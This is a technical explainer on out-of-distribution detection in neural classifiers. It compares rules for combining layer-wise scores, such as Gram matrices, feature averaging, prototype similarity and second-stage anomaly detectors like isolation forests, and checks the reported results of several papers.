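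$$G_\ell^{(p)} = \big( F_\ell^{\,p} \, (F_\ell^{\,p})^\top \big)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 1, \dots, 10,$$

with all powers and roots taken entry by entry. A higher $p$ gives strong activations more influence.

For every class, the engineer records the smallest and largest value of each entry among the training images that the classifier assigns to that class. When a new image arrives, the detector looks up the ranges for its predicted class. A value $v$ inside the range $[a, b]$ adds nothing to the score, and a value outside it adds its relative distance from the nearer end:

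$$\delta(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & a \le v \le b, \\ (a - v)/|a| & v < a, \\ (v - b)/|b| & v > b. \end{cases}$$

If an entry ranged from 10 to 50 for training images of dogs, a value of 30 adds 0, a value of 60 adds 0.2 and a value of 5 adds 0.5. The layer's score $\delta_\ell(x)$ is the sum over all entries and all ten orders. In the experiments, Sastry and Oore checked the sum of each row of the matrix instead of single entries, which needs far less storage and changed the results by less than half a percentage point.

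Every layer uses the ranges of the same class, so the detector can identify images that resemble one class at an early layer and another at the end.

### Dividing by the expected deviation

The size of $\delta_\ell$ depends on how many channels the layer has, among other things. Sastry and Oore therefore divide each layer's deviation by its average on held-out ID images before summing:

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\delta_\ell(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}[\delta_\ell]}.$$

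This average has to be computed on held-out images. The ranges are set from the training images, so a training image's values always fall within them and its deviation is zero at every layer. Averaging over training images would therefore make the divisor zero.

Suppose that ID images have an average deviation of 200 at one layer and 2 at another. An outlier has deviations of 220 and 20, so its deviation at the second layer is ten times the average. An ID image has deviations of 260 and 2, so it is only 30% above average at the first layer. But the ID image's raw sum is 262 and the outlier's is 240, which makes the ID image look more unusual. Dividing each deviation by its layer's average gives the outlier a score of $1.1 + 10 = 11.1$ and the ID image a score of $1.3 + 1 = 2.3$.

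The divisor acts as a layer weight that depends only on ID data. It makes each layer's deviation average 1 on ID inputs but doesn't equalise the spread, so layers whose deviations vary more still have more influence on the ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation would equalise the spread. Neither method uses information about which layers detect outliers well.

Sastry and Oore tested the detector with and without the division. The table shows the percentage of outliers it rejects when it accepts 95% of ID images.

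| Classifier | ID data | Outliers | With division | Raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 97.0 | 62.4 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.4 | 55.6 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 97.6 | 94.9 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| DenseNet | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 80.2 | 84.7 |
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 32.8 | 42.2 |

Excluding the pairs that combine CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, division raised the average share from 90.4% to 95.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from the ResNets, especially the one trained on CIFAR-100. Division made almost no difference for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10.

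In the last row, division made the detector clearly worse, possibly because a ResNet's deeper layers have more channels and so contribute more terms to the raw sum, which gives them extra weight. CIFAR-100 images have much the same textures as CIFAR-10 images and differ mainly in which objects they show, so extra weight on the deeper layers may help here. Sastry and Oore did not test this explanation, but they found that lower blocks were much more informative than higher ones for the outliers in their main comparison.

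With division, the Gram detector rejected more outliers than the Mahalanobis detector in 15 of 24 combinations of classifier, ID data and outliers, and about as many in another six, even though only the Mahalanobis detector was tuned on examples of the test outliers. The size of the lead is less certain. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN as the outliers, Sastry and Oore report that their detector rejected 97.6% of outliers and the Mahalanobis detector 87.8%. Lee and colleagues had reported 96.42% for their Mahalanobis detector with the same classifier and outliers, which would reduce the lead from about ten points to about one.

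With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, the CIFAR-10 ResNet detector had an AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 86.4% for the highest softmax probability. Sastry and Oore acknowledge that their method does not work well for outliers this close to the training data.

The recorded ranges are another weakness. A single odd training image can stretch a range, and ranges can only widen as the training set grows. In its software documentation, *Gram method*, DEEL replaces the minimum and maximum with quantiles, so more data makes the range more accurate instead of wider. DEEL reports that this improved detection in two small tests, one with handwritten digits and one with a CIFAR-10 ResNet and house numbers.

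### Averaging features in TRUSTED

All the rules so far compute one score per layer and then combine the scores. TRUSTED, the text detector of Colombo and colleagues, reverses the order. It averages the embeddings of all layers into a single vector,

$$\bar z(x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} z_\ell(x),$$

and then scores this vector once, by its IRW depth among the averaged embeddings of the training examples in the predicted class. Since depth is the slowest step, scoring once instead of twelve times saves a lot of computation.

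The average is the simplest member of a family called power means. For each coordinate of the embeddings, the power mean of order $p$ is

$$\Big( \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} z_\ell^{\,p} \Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and for non-negative inputs a larger $p$ moves the result towards the largest value. Colombo and colleagues chose $p = 1$ for simplicity and speed. Averaging is possible only because every layer of a transformer, the type of network behind BERT, outputs a vector of the same length. In a convolutional classifier such as ResNet, the number of channels changes from block to block, so the features can't be averaged directly.

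Colombo and colleagues fine-tuned three text encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on four datasets, with several random seeds and training lengths, and tested them on eight kinds of outlier. The average AUROC, in percent, depended heavily on the base score:

| Features scored | IRW depth | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| All layers, concatenated | 96.1 | 90.4 |
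| All layers, averaged (TRUSTED with depth) | 97.0 | 81.2 |

When the threshold was set to detect 95% of OOD inputs, averaging depth scores also cut the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged from 37.8% to 15.4%. But averaging Mahalanobis distances raised that share from 19.8% to 40.2%.

Colombo and colleagues suggest that Mahalanobis distance performs worse on combined layers because it assumes Gaussian features, which may be too strong an assumption there. This can only be a partial explanation, because if a class's embeddings at all layers were jointly Gaussian, their average would be too, so the problem must already exist in some of the earlier layers. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the drop either. Concatenating BERT's twelve layers gives a vector of more than nine thousand numbers, compared with 768 for the average, yet it hurt performance less.

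TRUSTED was not always the best detector. For classifiers trained on TREC, a set of questions sorted into six types, Mahalanobis distance on the last layer had an AUROC of 99.0%, compared with 97.6% for TRUSTED. For classifiers trained on the film reviews in SST2, TRUSTED had 93.8% and Mahalanobis distance 86.3%. With RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance overtook TRUSTED after about 10,000 fine-tuning steps.

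### Averaging features or averaging scores

Averaging features keeps the direction in which an input differs from the training data. Averaging scores loses it, because each score measures only how far the input differs at one layer. Which method works better depends on whether the differences at separate layers point in the same direction.

Suppose ID embeddings vary independently at each of twelve layers, with a standard deviation of 1 along one direction in feature space. A film review shifted by 1 in that direction at every layer is unremarkable at any single layer. Averaging the embeddings preserves the shift but reduces the ID standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$, so the review is about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. If we average the squared distances instead, ID inputs have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.41, and the review's expected score is 2,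 only about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The layers of a real network are correlated, which reduces both the 3.5 and the 2.4.

Now suppose the review is shifted 3 units in one direction at six layers and 3 units in the opposite direction at the other six. The shifts cancel in the average embedding, which looks normal. But the average squared distance is 10, compared with 1 for ID inputs, so averaging the scores easily detects the review.

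Feature averaging is also sensitive to scale. If the embeddings at some layers have much larger norms than those at others, those layers dominate the average, and dividing the final score by a constant can't correct this because the layers have already been mixed. With score averaging, the engineer can rescale each layer's score and check the separate scores to see which layer made an input look unusual.

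Neither approach detects input B reliably. Averaging its two scores gives a mean of 0.5, which hides it. The scores aren't enough to work out the effect of averaging features, because they don't include the directions of B's embeddings.

### Prototype Fusion

Prototype Fusion, the 2026 image detector of Gul and colleagues, averages scores and avoids the worst of the scale problem by using cosine similarity, which can't exceed 1 at any layer. At each chosen layer, the engineer averages every channel over the image to get one vector and rescales the vector to length 1. Averaging these vectors over the ID examples of class $c$, and rescaling again, gives a prototype $p_{\ell,c}$. For a new image with rescaled vector $\tilde z_\ell(x)$, the score is

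$$s(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \max_c \, \tilde z_\ell(x)^\top p_{\ell,c}.$$

Here $L$ counts only the chosen layers. The detector stores one vector for each class at each layer instead of the whole training set. Five to ten percent of the ID data was enough for good prototypes, although results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) kept improving slightly up to about 25%.

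Prototype Fusion picks the closest class separately at each layer, as the detector of Lee and colleagues does, whereas the Gram detector and TRUSTED use the predicted class at every layer.

Layer scores with the same upper limit can also differ in spread. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, ID images had similarities close to 1 at all three chosen layers, while outliers mostly fell between 0.75 and 0.90, and the gap was wider at the deeper layers. The layer with the widest gap or the most variation among ID images has the most influence, even though the weights are equal. Gul and colleagues don't divide the layer scores by an ID average or standard deviation.

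They use the outputs of the last three residual stages, the large groups of layers into which a ResNet is divided, but give no rule for choosing them. Weighting the three stages equally worked better than using the last features alone or favouring the early, middle or late stage. However, they made these comparisons by measuring AUROC and FPR95 on outlier datasets. The finished detector runs without outliers, but the evidence for its layers and weights depends on them, so an engineer with a different network has no outlier-free procedure for choosing either. Leaving out the early layers is also a weighting decision, because it gives them a weight of zero.

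On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Prototype Fusion scored 95.00%, and the runner-up, ESOOD, which picks a layer for each image, scored 92.66%. Results on ImageNet were more mixed. The table gives average AUROC in percent over four outlier datasets for two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and RegNet.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype Fusion | 87.00 | 89.40 |
| LaREx | 88.99 | 90.49 |
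| ReAct | 26.55 | 92.92 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.62 | 61.48 |
| Highest softmax probability | 79.04 | 83.86 |

ReAct, which caps unusually strong activations, beat Prototype Fusion by 3.52 points on RegNet. LaREx, which measures how much the features vary under random dropout, had a higher AUROC than Prototype Fusion on both classifiers, although Gul and colleagues describe Prototype Fusion as the best method on ResNet-50 and the second-best on RegNet. But Prototype Fusion had a lower FPR95 than LaREx on both (43.02% against 45.62%, and 37.43% against 42.35%).

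ReAct's AUROC on ResNet-50 is 26.55%, so far below chance that reversing its scores would raise it to 73.45%. This baseline may have been set up incorrectly, so outperforming it is only weak evidence that a method works well.

Some of the CIFAR averages also need correcting. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Gul and colleagues give Prototype Fusion an average of 88.90%, but its two results, 67.57% on CIFAR-10 images and 96.33% on SVHN, average 81.95%. With the other rows recalculated the same way, Prototype Fusion ranks behind LaREx (84.31%), ESOOD (84.01%) and ViM (82.67%), which combines the logits with a measure of how far the features fall outside their main directions of variation. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, Gul and colleagues claim in the text that Prototype Fusion leads ESOOD by about two points, but their table shows 85.00% for Prototype Fusion and 84.99% for ESOOD.

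The 67.57% is also lower than the 75.72% obtained with the highest softmax probability. Like the Gram detector, Prototype Fusion works well on house numbers and textures but poorly when the outliers are photographs of similar objects.

### When equal weights work

We can calculate how many layers have to be informative before averaging pays off. Suppose that the scores at all $L$ layers are standardised and Gaussian, and that every pair of layers has correlation $\rho$ across ID inputs. Outliers have the same correlations but score $d$ standard deviations higher at $k$ of the layers and look normal at the rest. The mean score then rises by $kd/L$, and its standard deviation is

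$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (L-1)\rho}{L}}.$$

The mean therefore separates outliers better than a single informative layer does only if

$$k > \sqrt{L \, \big(1 + (L-1)\rho\big)}.$$

Four informative layers out of twelve are enough if the layers are independent, but eleven are needed if their correlation is 0.8. The next table shows the share of outliers caught in the two extreme cases when the threshold flags 5% of ID inputs.

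| Outliers | One informative layer | Mean of 12, $\rho = 0$ | Mean of 12, $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations higher at one layer | 99% | 31% | 10% |
| 1 standard deviation higher at every layer | 26% | 97% | 30% |

Equal weights are a sound choice when the scores are on the same scale and outliers are mildly unusual at most layers, especially if the layers make different mistakes. When only one layer of a twelve-layer model detects the outliers, noise from the other eleven hides its signal in the average. Strong correlation between the layers' scores makes this worse, because the noise is then mostly shared and doesn't cancel.

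Averaging across layers can either hurt or help detection in text classifiers, depending on the score. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* reports that averaging Mahalanobis distances over the layers gave an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.92 for the last layer alone. Averaging cosine similarities gave 0.93, compared with 0.92 for the last layer. The scores were averaged raw, so the drop for Mahalanobis distance could come from differences in scale between layers as well as from uninformative layers.

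An engineer without outlier data can't identify the single informative layer in the table. Picking one of the twelve layers at random would catch about 13% of the outliers in the first row on average, since a wrong pick catches only 5%. The mean catches more than that if the layers are independent (31%) and slightly fewer if they are highly correlated (10%).

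## Anomaly detectors trained on vectors of layer scores

Averaging misses input B because it ignores how the layers' scores normally vary together. An engineer can learn this pattern from the score vectors of training examples, without any outliers, and then check whether a new input's vector resembles them. Darrin, Staerman and colleagues apply this idea to text in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*. They feed the base scores to a second, much smaller anomaly detector trained only on ID data.

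### One detector per class

For a classifier with $L$ layers and $C$ classes, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the score table of every training example.
2. For each class $y$, take the examples labelled $y$ and keep only column $y$ of their tables. These $N_y$ vectors of length $L$ are the reference set $R_y$.
3. Fit an anomaly detector $A_y$ on $R_y$.
4. For a new input $x$, compute the score table and give column $y$, written $s_y(x)$, to detector $A_y$. Do this for every class.
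5. Take the lowest of the $C$ results and flag the input if it exceeds the threshold $\gamma$.

The final score is therefore

$$s(x) = \min_{y} A_y\big(s_y(x)\big).$$

A bank with 77 intents and a twelve-layer encoder needs 77 detectors, each of which works with twelve numbers.

The method takes the minimum because an ID message only has to fit one class. An average would mostly reflect the 76 intents unrelated to the message. A film review should get high scores from all 77 detectors, so its minimum should be high too. But an outlier has 77 chances to resemble some class. The detectors' scores must also be comparable, because a detector that gives low scores to everything would let outliers through.

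The alternative is to fit one detector on all 924 numbers. When Darrin and colleagues tried this, the average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.83 with isolation forest as the detector, and from 0.87 to chance with local outlier factor.

A message has the same vector of maximum cosine similarity scores for every class, because this score is not computed separately for each class. Only the reference sets can differ between classes.

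### Mahalanobis distance on the score vector

Any anomaly detector can serve as $A_y$, including the three base scores. To use Mahalanobis distance a second time, the engineer computes the mean $m_y$ and covariance $V_y$ of the reference vectors and scores a new vector by

$$A_y(s_y) = (s_y - m_y)^\top V_y^{-1} (s_y - m_y).$$

The second covariance matrix is much easier to estimate than the first because it has far fewer distinct entries. It has 78 for vectors of twelve scores, while the first has 295,296 for embeddings of 768 numbers.

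In the two-layer example, the scores have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8, and the squared distance can be split into two terms:

$$\frac{(s_1 + s_2)^2}{3.6} + \frac{(s_1 - s_2)^2}{0.4}.$$

The first term measures how unusual the layers are together, and the second measures how much they disagree. Disagreement counts nine times as much because it is rare among ID inputs. Input A, at (2, 2), gets $4.4 + 0 = 4.4$. Input B, at (2, −1), gets $0.3 + 22.5 = 22.8$, so it ranks above A, whereas the mean ranks A above B.

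If the ID scores are Gaussian, 5% of them have a squared distance above 6.0. A threshold of 6.0 flags B but not A, because about 11% of ID inputs are further out than A and only about one in 90,000 is further out than B.

We can also compare the rules on whole populations of outliers centred on A or B, with the same covariance as the ID scores and thresholds that flag 5% of ID inputs:

| Rule | Outliers centred on A | Outliers centred on B |
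|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two scores | 68% | 13% |
| Weights fitted on outliers centred on B | 8% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance on the score vector | 46% | 99% |

Mahalanobis distance detects fewer A-type outliers than the mean does, because ID inputs whose layers disagree use up part of its 5% false-alarm allowance. But it detects nearly all B-type outliers without having been fitted on any.

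It assumes that the reference vectors form a single elliptical cloud. If a class has two separate groups of messages, such as short questions and long complaints, a vector in the empty space between them can be close to the overall mean and look normal.

### Isolation forest

An isolation forest measures how quickly random splits separate a vector from the others, without assuming any shape for the cloud of vectors. For each tree, the algorithm draws a random subsample of the reference vectors. It then picks a random feature, here one layer's score, and a random split value within that feature's range, as *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (2026) describes in an application to network intrusions. It repeats this within each branch until every vector is alone.

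A new vector follows the same splits until it reaches a leaf, and the number of splits is its path length $h$. Paths are short in sparse regions, where there are few reference vectors left to separate. The anomaly score, as given in *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026), is

$$2^{-\mathbb{E}[h(s)]/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

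where the expectation is the average over trees, $n$ is the size of the subsample and $H(m)$ is approximately $\ln m + 0.577$. The divisor $c(n)$ is the path length expected for a tree built from $n$ points. With $n = 256$ it is about 10.2, so an average path length of 4 gives a score of 0.76 and an average path length of 12 gives 0.44.

Suppose the reference set contains only (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the two layers always agree. A new vector at (1, 1) takes 2.5 splits on average to reach a leaf. A vector at (3, 3), at the end of the line, takes 1.83, and so does one at (3, 0), whose scores are each within the normal range but don't match. The forest therefore treats an extreme vector and a mismatched one as equally unusual, whereas the mean detects only the first and Mahalanobis distance gives much more weight to the second.

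The example also shows that the isolation forest, like IRW depth, can't distinguish a slightly extreme input from a very extreme one. All split values lie within the range of the reference vectors, so a vector at (30, 30) follows the same path as one at (3, 3) and gets the same score.

Rescaling a layer's scores rescales its split values too, so the forest's results don't change. The layers therefore don't need to be on a common scale, which is useful because raw Mahalanobis distances can differ greatly between layers.

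An engineer can also find out which layers led to a decision. Darrin and colleagues did this with SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. They trained a BERT classifier on Go-Emotions, a dataset of comments labelled by emotion, and fitted an isolation forest to its Mahalanobis scores. The most important layer differed between two outlier datasets, and it was not the last layer or the logits for either one. Because an isolation forest chooses its splits at random, they repeated their experiments with ten random seeds. Some layers swapped places in the ranking, but unimportant layers did not become much more important. *Signatures to help interpretability of anomalies* (2025) reworks the anomaly score itself to show which features contributed most.

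The approach has since spread beyond classifiers. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) fits an isolation forest on trajectories from benign prompts to flag attempts to bypass a language model's safeguards.

### Local outlier factor

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded a vector's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. Let $N_k(s)$ be the $k$ reference vectors nearest to $s$, and let $d_k(s')$ be the distance from $s'$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The local density is

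$$\mathrm{dens}(s) = \left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{s' \in N_k(s)} \max\{ d_k(s'),\, \lVert s - s' \rVert \} \right)^{-1},$$

and the score is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density at $s$:

$$\mathrm{LOF}(s) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{s' \in N_k(s)} \frac{\mathrm{dens}(s')}{\mathrm{dens}(s)}.$$

A value near 1 is normal, and a larger value means that the vector lies in a sparser place than its neighbours do. (The appendix of Darrin and colleagues' paper omits the inverse in the density, which would reverse the meaning of the score.)

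Suppose a class has a tight group of score vectors spaced 0.1 apart in a line and a loose group spaced 1 apart. With $k = 1$, a new vector 0.5 beyond the end of the tight group has a density of 2, its neighbour has a density of 10, and the LOF is 5. A new vector 0.5 beyond the end of the loose group has a LOF of 1. A gap of 0.5 is therefore suspicious next to the tight group but ordinary next to the loose one, a distinction that a single Mahalanobis distance for the whole class can't make.

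LOF can also detect input B. With Gaussian ID scores, the density at A is almost 10,000 times the density at B, so B's nearest neighbours would be some distance away, in a much denser region. However, LOF uses ordinary distances, so a layer with large raw scores can dominate the others. The engineer should therefore standardise the layers first. The result also depends on $k$. If the training data contains five unusual messages with similar score vectors, LOF with $k = 3$ will treat a sixth such message as normal.

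### Cosine similarity and IRW depth as second-stage detectors

Cosine similarity compares the direction of a new score vector with those of the reference vectors, so it depends on the relative sizes of the layer scores but not on their overall size. Suppose ID inputs have distances of about (10, 10) at two layers. An outlier at (20, 20) has the same direction and a similarity of 1, so the detector misses it, although it is twice as far from the training data at both layers. An outlier at (20, 10) has a similarity of 0.95 and stands out if the ratio between the two distances varies little among ID inputs.

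Standardising the scores centres the reference vectors on zero, which changes what the directions mean. An ordinary input at (0.2, −0.1) then has the same direction as B. With many reference vectors and only two layers, almost every direction is close to that of some reference vector, so neither A nor B looks unusual. With twelve layers there are far more possible directions, so an unusual one is less likely to match a reference vector.

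IRW depth is an average over random directions. B is far outside the reference set along the directions that measure the difference between the two layers, but close to the middle along many others. For a large Gaussian reference set, A has a depth of about 0.06 and B about 0.13, so A is the more unusual of the two, as it is under the mean. B is more unusual under Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by how much ID inputs vary along it and so lets one very unusual direction dominate.

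### Inputs that are unusually typical

Except for cosine similarity, these detectors flag score vectors that are rare among ID inputs, and a vector can be rare because its scores are unusually low. An input at (−2, −2) is closer to the training data than usual at both layers, but it has the same Mahalanobis distance as A, and an isolation forest or LOF would score it much like A. The mean would rank it among the most normal inputs.

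There is a good case for flagging such inputs, because in high dimensions hardly any examples lie close to the mean of their own class. If a class's embeddings are Gaussian in 768 dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distances average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. An embedding exactly at the mean has a distance of 0, which is the most typical base score possible but almost 20 standard deviations below the average for ID inputs. An empty message or a blank image might produce an embedding like this.

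In the opposite case, a customer's message is identical to a training example. Its maximum cosine similarity is 1 at every layer, which may be rare among new messages. Flagging it as an anomaly would be a mistake, because the classifier was trained on this kind of message.

Input B differs from both because its layer-1 score is high. It is suspicious because its layer-2 score doesn't confirm what the layer-1 score indicates. The film review that a later layer places among complaints about late cards could produce this pattern.

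One compromise is to replace every below-average score with the average before computing the Mahalanobis distance. Input B becomes (2, 0) and still has a squared distance of 11.1, while (−2, −2) becomes (0, 0) and passes. Input A's squared distance stays at 4.4, but the share of ID inputs that score higher falls from 11% to about 4.7%. A threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs then flags B easily and A narrowly. The drawback is that a blank input at the centre of a class always passes.

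### The self-match problem

The reference set should represent the score vectors of new ID inputs. Darrin and colleagues define it by scoring every training example against the training set, which includes that example. With maximum cosine similarity, each example's nearest neighbour is itself, with a similarity of 1, so every reference vector is $(-1, \dots, -1)$. The reference set therefore contains no information about how ID scores vary.

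This breaks most second-stage detectors:

- The covariance matrix is zero, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.
- An isolation forest has nothing to split.
- The local densities are infinite, which leaves LOF undefined.
- Along practically every direction, all reference vectors lie on the same side of a new vector. Its IRW depth is 0 whether it is a banking question or a film review.

Only cosine similarity still gives varying results, and these measure nothing more than how equal the new input's scores are across layers.

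The same thing can happen with Mahalanobis distance as the base score if a class has no more training examples than the embedding has dimensions, which is likely with 77 intents, and the engineer uses a pseudo-inverse of the class covariance. If the examples' embeddings are linearly independent, each then has a squared distance of exactly $N_y - 1$, so with 100 messages in a class, all 100 reference vectors are $(99, \dots, 99)$. This happens because the covariance has enough free dimensions to fit every example individually, which places them all equally far from the mean. A covariance pooled over all classes reduces the problem. IRW depth is barely affected, because including the example itself changes the share along each direction by at most $1/N_y$.

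One remedy is to leave each example out of its own comparison. For cosine similarity, this only requires ignoring the diagonal of the similarity matrix. The other is to hold out some ID data, compute the class statistics or nearest neighbours from the rest, and build the reference set from the held-out data. Sastry and Oore needed held-out images for a similar reason, since training images always have zero deviation in their Gram detector.

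Held-out data are safer if there are enough of them, because the classifier was trained on the training examples and may have pulled their embeddings closer together than those of new messages. Excluding an example from the set it is compared with doesn't undo that. For the same reason, a threshold $\gamma$ that flags 5% of training examples may flag considerably more than 5% of new ID messages.

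Darrin and colleagues don't mention excluding self-matches or using held-out data. But they report an AUROC of 0.99 for cosine similarity followed by IRW depth, which would be impossible if all the reference vectors were identical, because every new input would then have a depth of 0. Their experiments must have avoided the problem in some way the paper doesn't describe. Their code could show how, and they promised in an early version of the paper to publish it, but there doesn't appear to be a public release. Anyone who implements the method from the written description should exclude self-matches.

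### Comparing trajectories in the functional-data detector

Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an image's layer scores as a curve, or trajectory, through the network. The name comes from functional data analysis, a branch of statistics in which each observation is a whole curve. Their base score at layer $\ell$ is

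$$d_\ell(x) = \sum_{y=1}^{C} \sigma_y(x) \, \frac{\langle z_\ell, \mu_{\ell,y} \rangle}{\lVert \mu_{\ell,y} \rVert},$$

where $\sigma_y(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $y$ and $\mu_{\ell,y}$ is the class mean. It measures how far the embedding extends in the direction of the classes that the classifier considers likely. Here a higher score means more typical, the reverse of the usual orientation. The logits count as an extra layer.

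To put the layers on a common scale, they divide each layer's score by its maximum over the training set, $M_\ell$. They then average the rescaled training trajectories to get a reference trajectory $\bar u$, and score a new image by

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L+1} \frac{d_\ell(x)}{M_\ell} \, \bar u_\ell.$$

The detector flags the image if this score is too low.

The method is motivated by the shape of the trajectory, but its formula is a weighted sum with weights fixed by ID data, as Dadalto and colleagues acknowledge. The order of the layers therefore does not affect the result. Suppose the reference trajectory is (0.5, 0.8). An image that follows it exactly scores $0.25 + 0.64 = 0.89$. An image at (0.82, 0.6) also scores $0.41 + 0.48 = 0.89$, even though its trajectory falls where the reference rises. The detector is thus closer to averaging than to the anomaly detectors of Darrin and colleagues,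 and it could miss an input like the second image.

It nevertheless did well on ImageNet in 2023. The table compares its averages over four outlier datasets, in percent, with the best result on each metric among twelve other detectors. "Rejected" is the share of outliers the detector rejects when it accepts 95% of ID images.

| Classifier | AUROC | Best other AUROC | Rejected | Best other rejected |
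|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 74.5 | 67.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.2 | 89.4 | 69.2 | 60.1 |
| BiT-S-101 | 90.0 | 85.3 | 63.1 | 47.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 87.8 | 82.2 | 50.3 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B-16 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 44.7 | 58.8 |

The detector led on all four convolutional networks but not on ViT-B-16, a transformer. Using Mahalanobis distance as the base score raised the detector's AUROC on the transformer to 88.8%, just above the 88.2% that Mahalanobis distance achieved on a single layer. Dadalto and colleagues claim some larger gains in the text than their results show. For MobileNetV3, they describe a gain of 9.2 points in AUROC, but the detector's lead over the next best is 5.6 points.

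They also tested whether standard anomaly detectors could make better use of the same trajectories. With DenseNet-121, the averages over the four outlier datasets were:

| Rule | AUROC | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with the reference trajectory | 92.4 | 68.6 |
| Second-to-last layer only | 90.5 | 65.3 |
| One-class SVM | 87.0 | 60.8 |
| Euclidean distance | 86.9 | 60.4 |
| Isolation forest | 85.6 | 56.1 |
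| Mahalanobis distance | 80.1 | 40.3 |

A one-class SVM learns a boundary around the training data. All four anomaly detectors did worse on average than a single layer, but they all beat it on Textures, a collection of close-up patterns.

Dadalto and colleagues suggest that the anomaly detectors failed because the scores of successive layers depend strongly on each other. This doesn't fit the results well, since Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between layers, did worst, and the weighted sum, which ignores them, did best. Another possible reason, which the experiment doesn't test, is that all four detectors also flag images that fit their class unusually well, whereas the weighted sum flags only images with low scores. If the outliers mostly have low scores, flagging the unusually good fits adds false alarms and catches few outliers.

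The detectors in this comparison also used one reference set for all 1,000 classes, while Darrin and colleagues used one per class. But separate reference sets may not be enough to make combining layers worthwhile for images. When Darrin and colleagues tested a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR, the last layer was usually the best, and combining layers did not clearly improve on it.

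## What tests on text classifiers found

Darrin and colleagues reported much larger gains from combining layers in text classifiers than in their vision transformer. Their 2023 experiments used the text encoders that were standard at the time and a benchmark they built for the purpose, MILTOOD-C (multilingual text OOD detection for classification).

### The MILTOOD-C benchmark

The benchmark's classification tasks are in English, French, Spanish and German and have between 2 and 150 classes. They include sorting film reviews by sentiment, questions by type and requests to a voice assistant by intent. For each task, Darrin and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on one dataset and used other datasets in the same language as outliers, because every method easily detected a change of language.

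The paper reports 180 dataset pairs in one place and 186 in another, and its appendix lists 176, of which 110 are English. It names six encoders: three versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and DistilBERT.

FPR95 is the false-alarm rate on ID inputs, with OOD as the positive class. The table shows averages over all pairs and encoders and, except in the softmax row, over the three base scores (Mahalanobis distance, cosine similarity and IRW depth).

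| Rule | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest on the score vectors | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Last layer only | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Mean of the layer scores | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Features averaged over layers (power mean) | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Oracle layer | 0.94 | – |

A bank with average results would wrongly flag 42% of ordinary messages if it used the last layer and 21% if it used the isolation forest, though even 21% is too many for most uses.

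### Results by base score

The gain depends heavily on the base score, and the next table gives the average AUROC for each. The middle five rows are for anomaly detectors fitted on the score vectors of each class.

| Rule | Mahalanobis distance | Cosine similarity | IRW depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Mean of the layer scores | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Isolation forest | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
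| Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| IRW depth | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Oracle layer | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Most of the isolation forest's overall lead comes from IRW depth, which does badly on the last layer. With either of the other base scores, the last layer alone reaches 0.92 and the isolation forest adds only 0.02. It reduces false alarms by more, lowering FPR95 from 0.25 to 0.19 with Mahalanobis distance, from 0.22 to 0.12 with cosine similarity, and from 0.79 to 0.34 with IRW depth.

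The last-layer result for IRW depth looks too low. In 2022, Colombo and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.926 for it, and 0.970 for depth on averaged features. On MILTOOD-C the same two rules get 0.66 and 0.74, although the two papers' results for Mahalanobis distance are roughly similar. Harder outliers could explain part of the gap, but even for classifiers trained on the TREC questions, depth on averaged features falls from 0.976 to 0.72.

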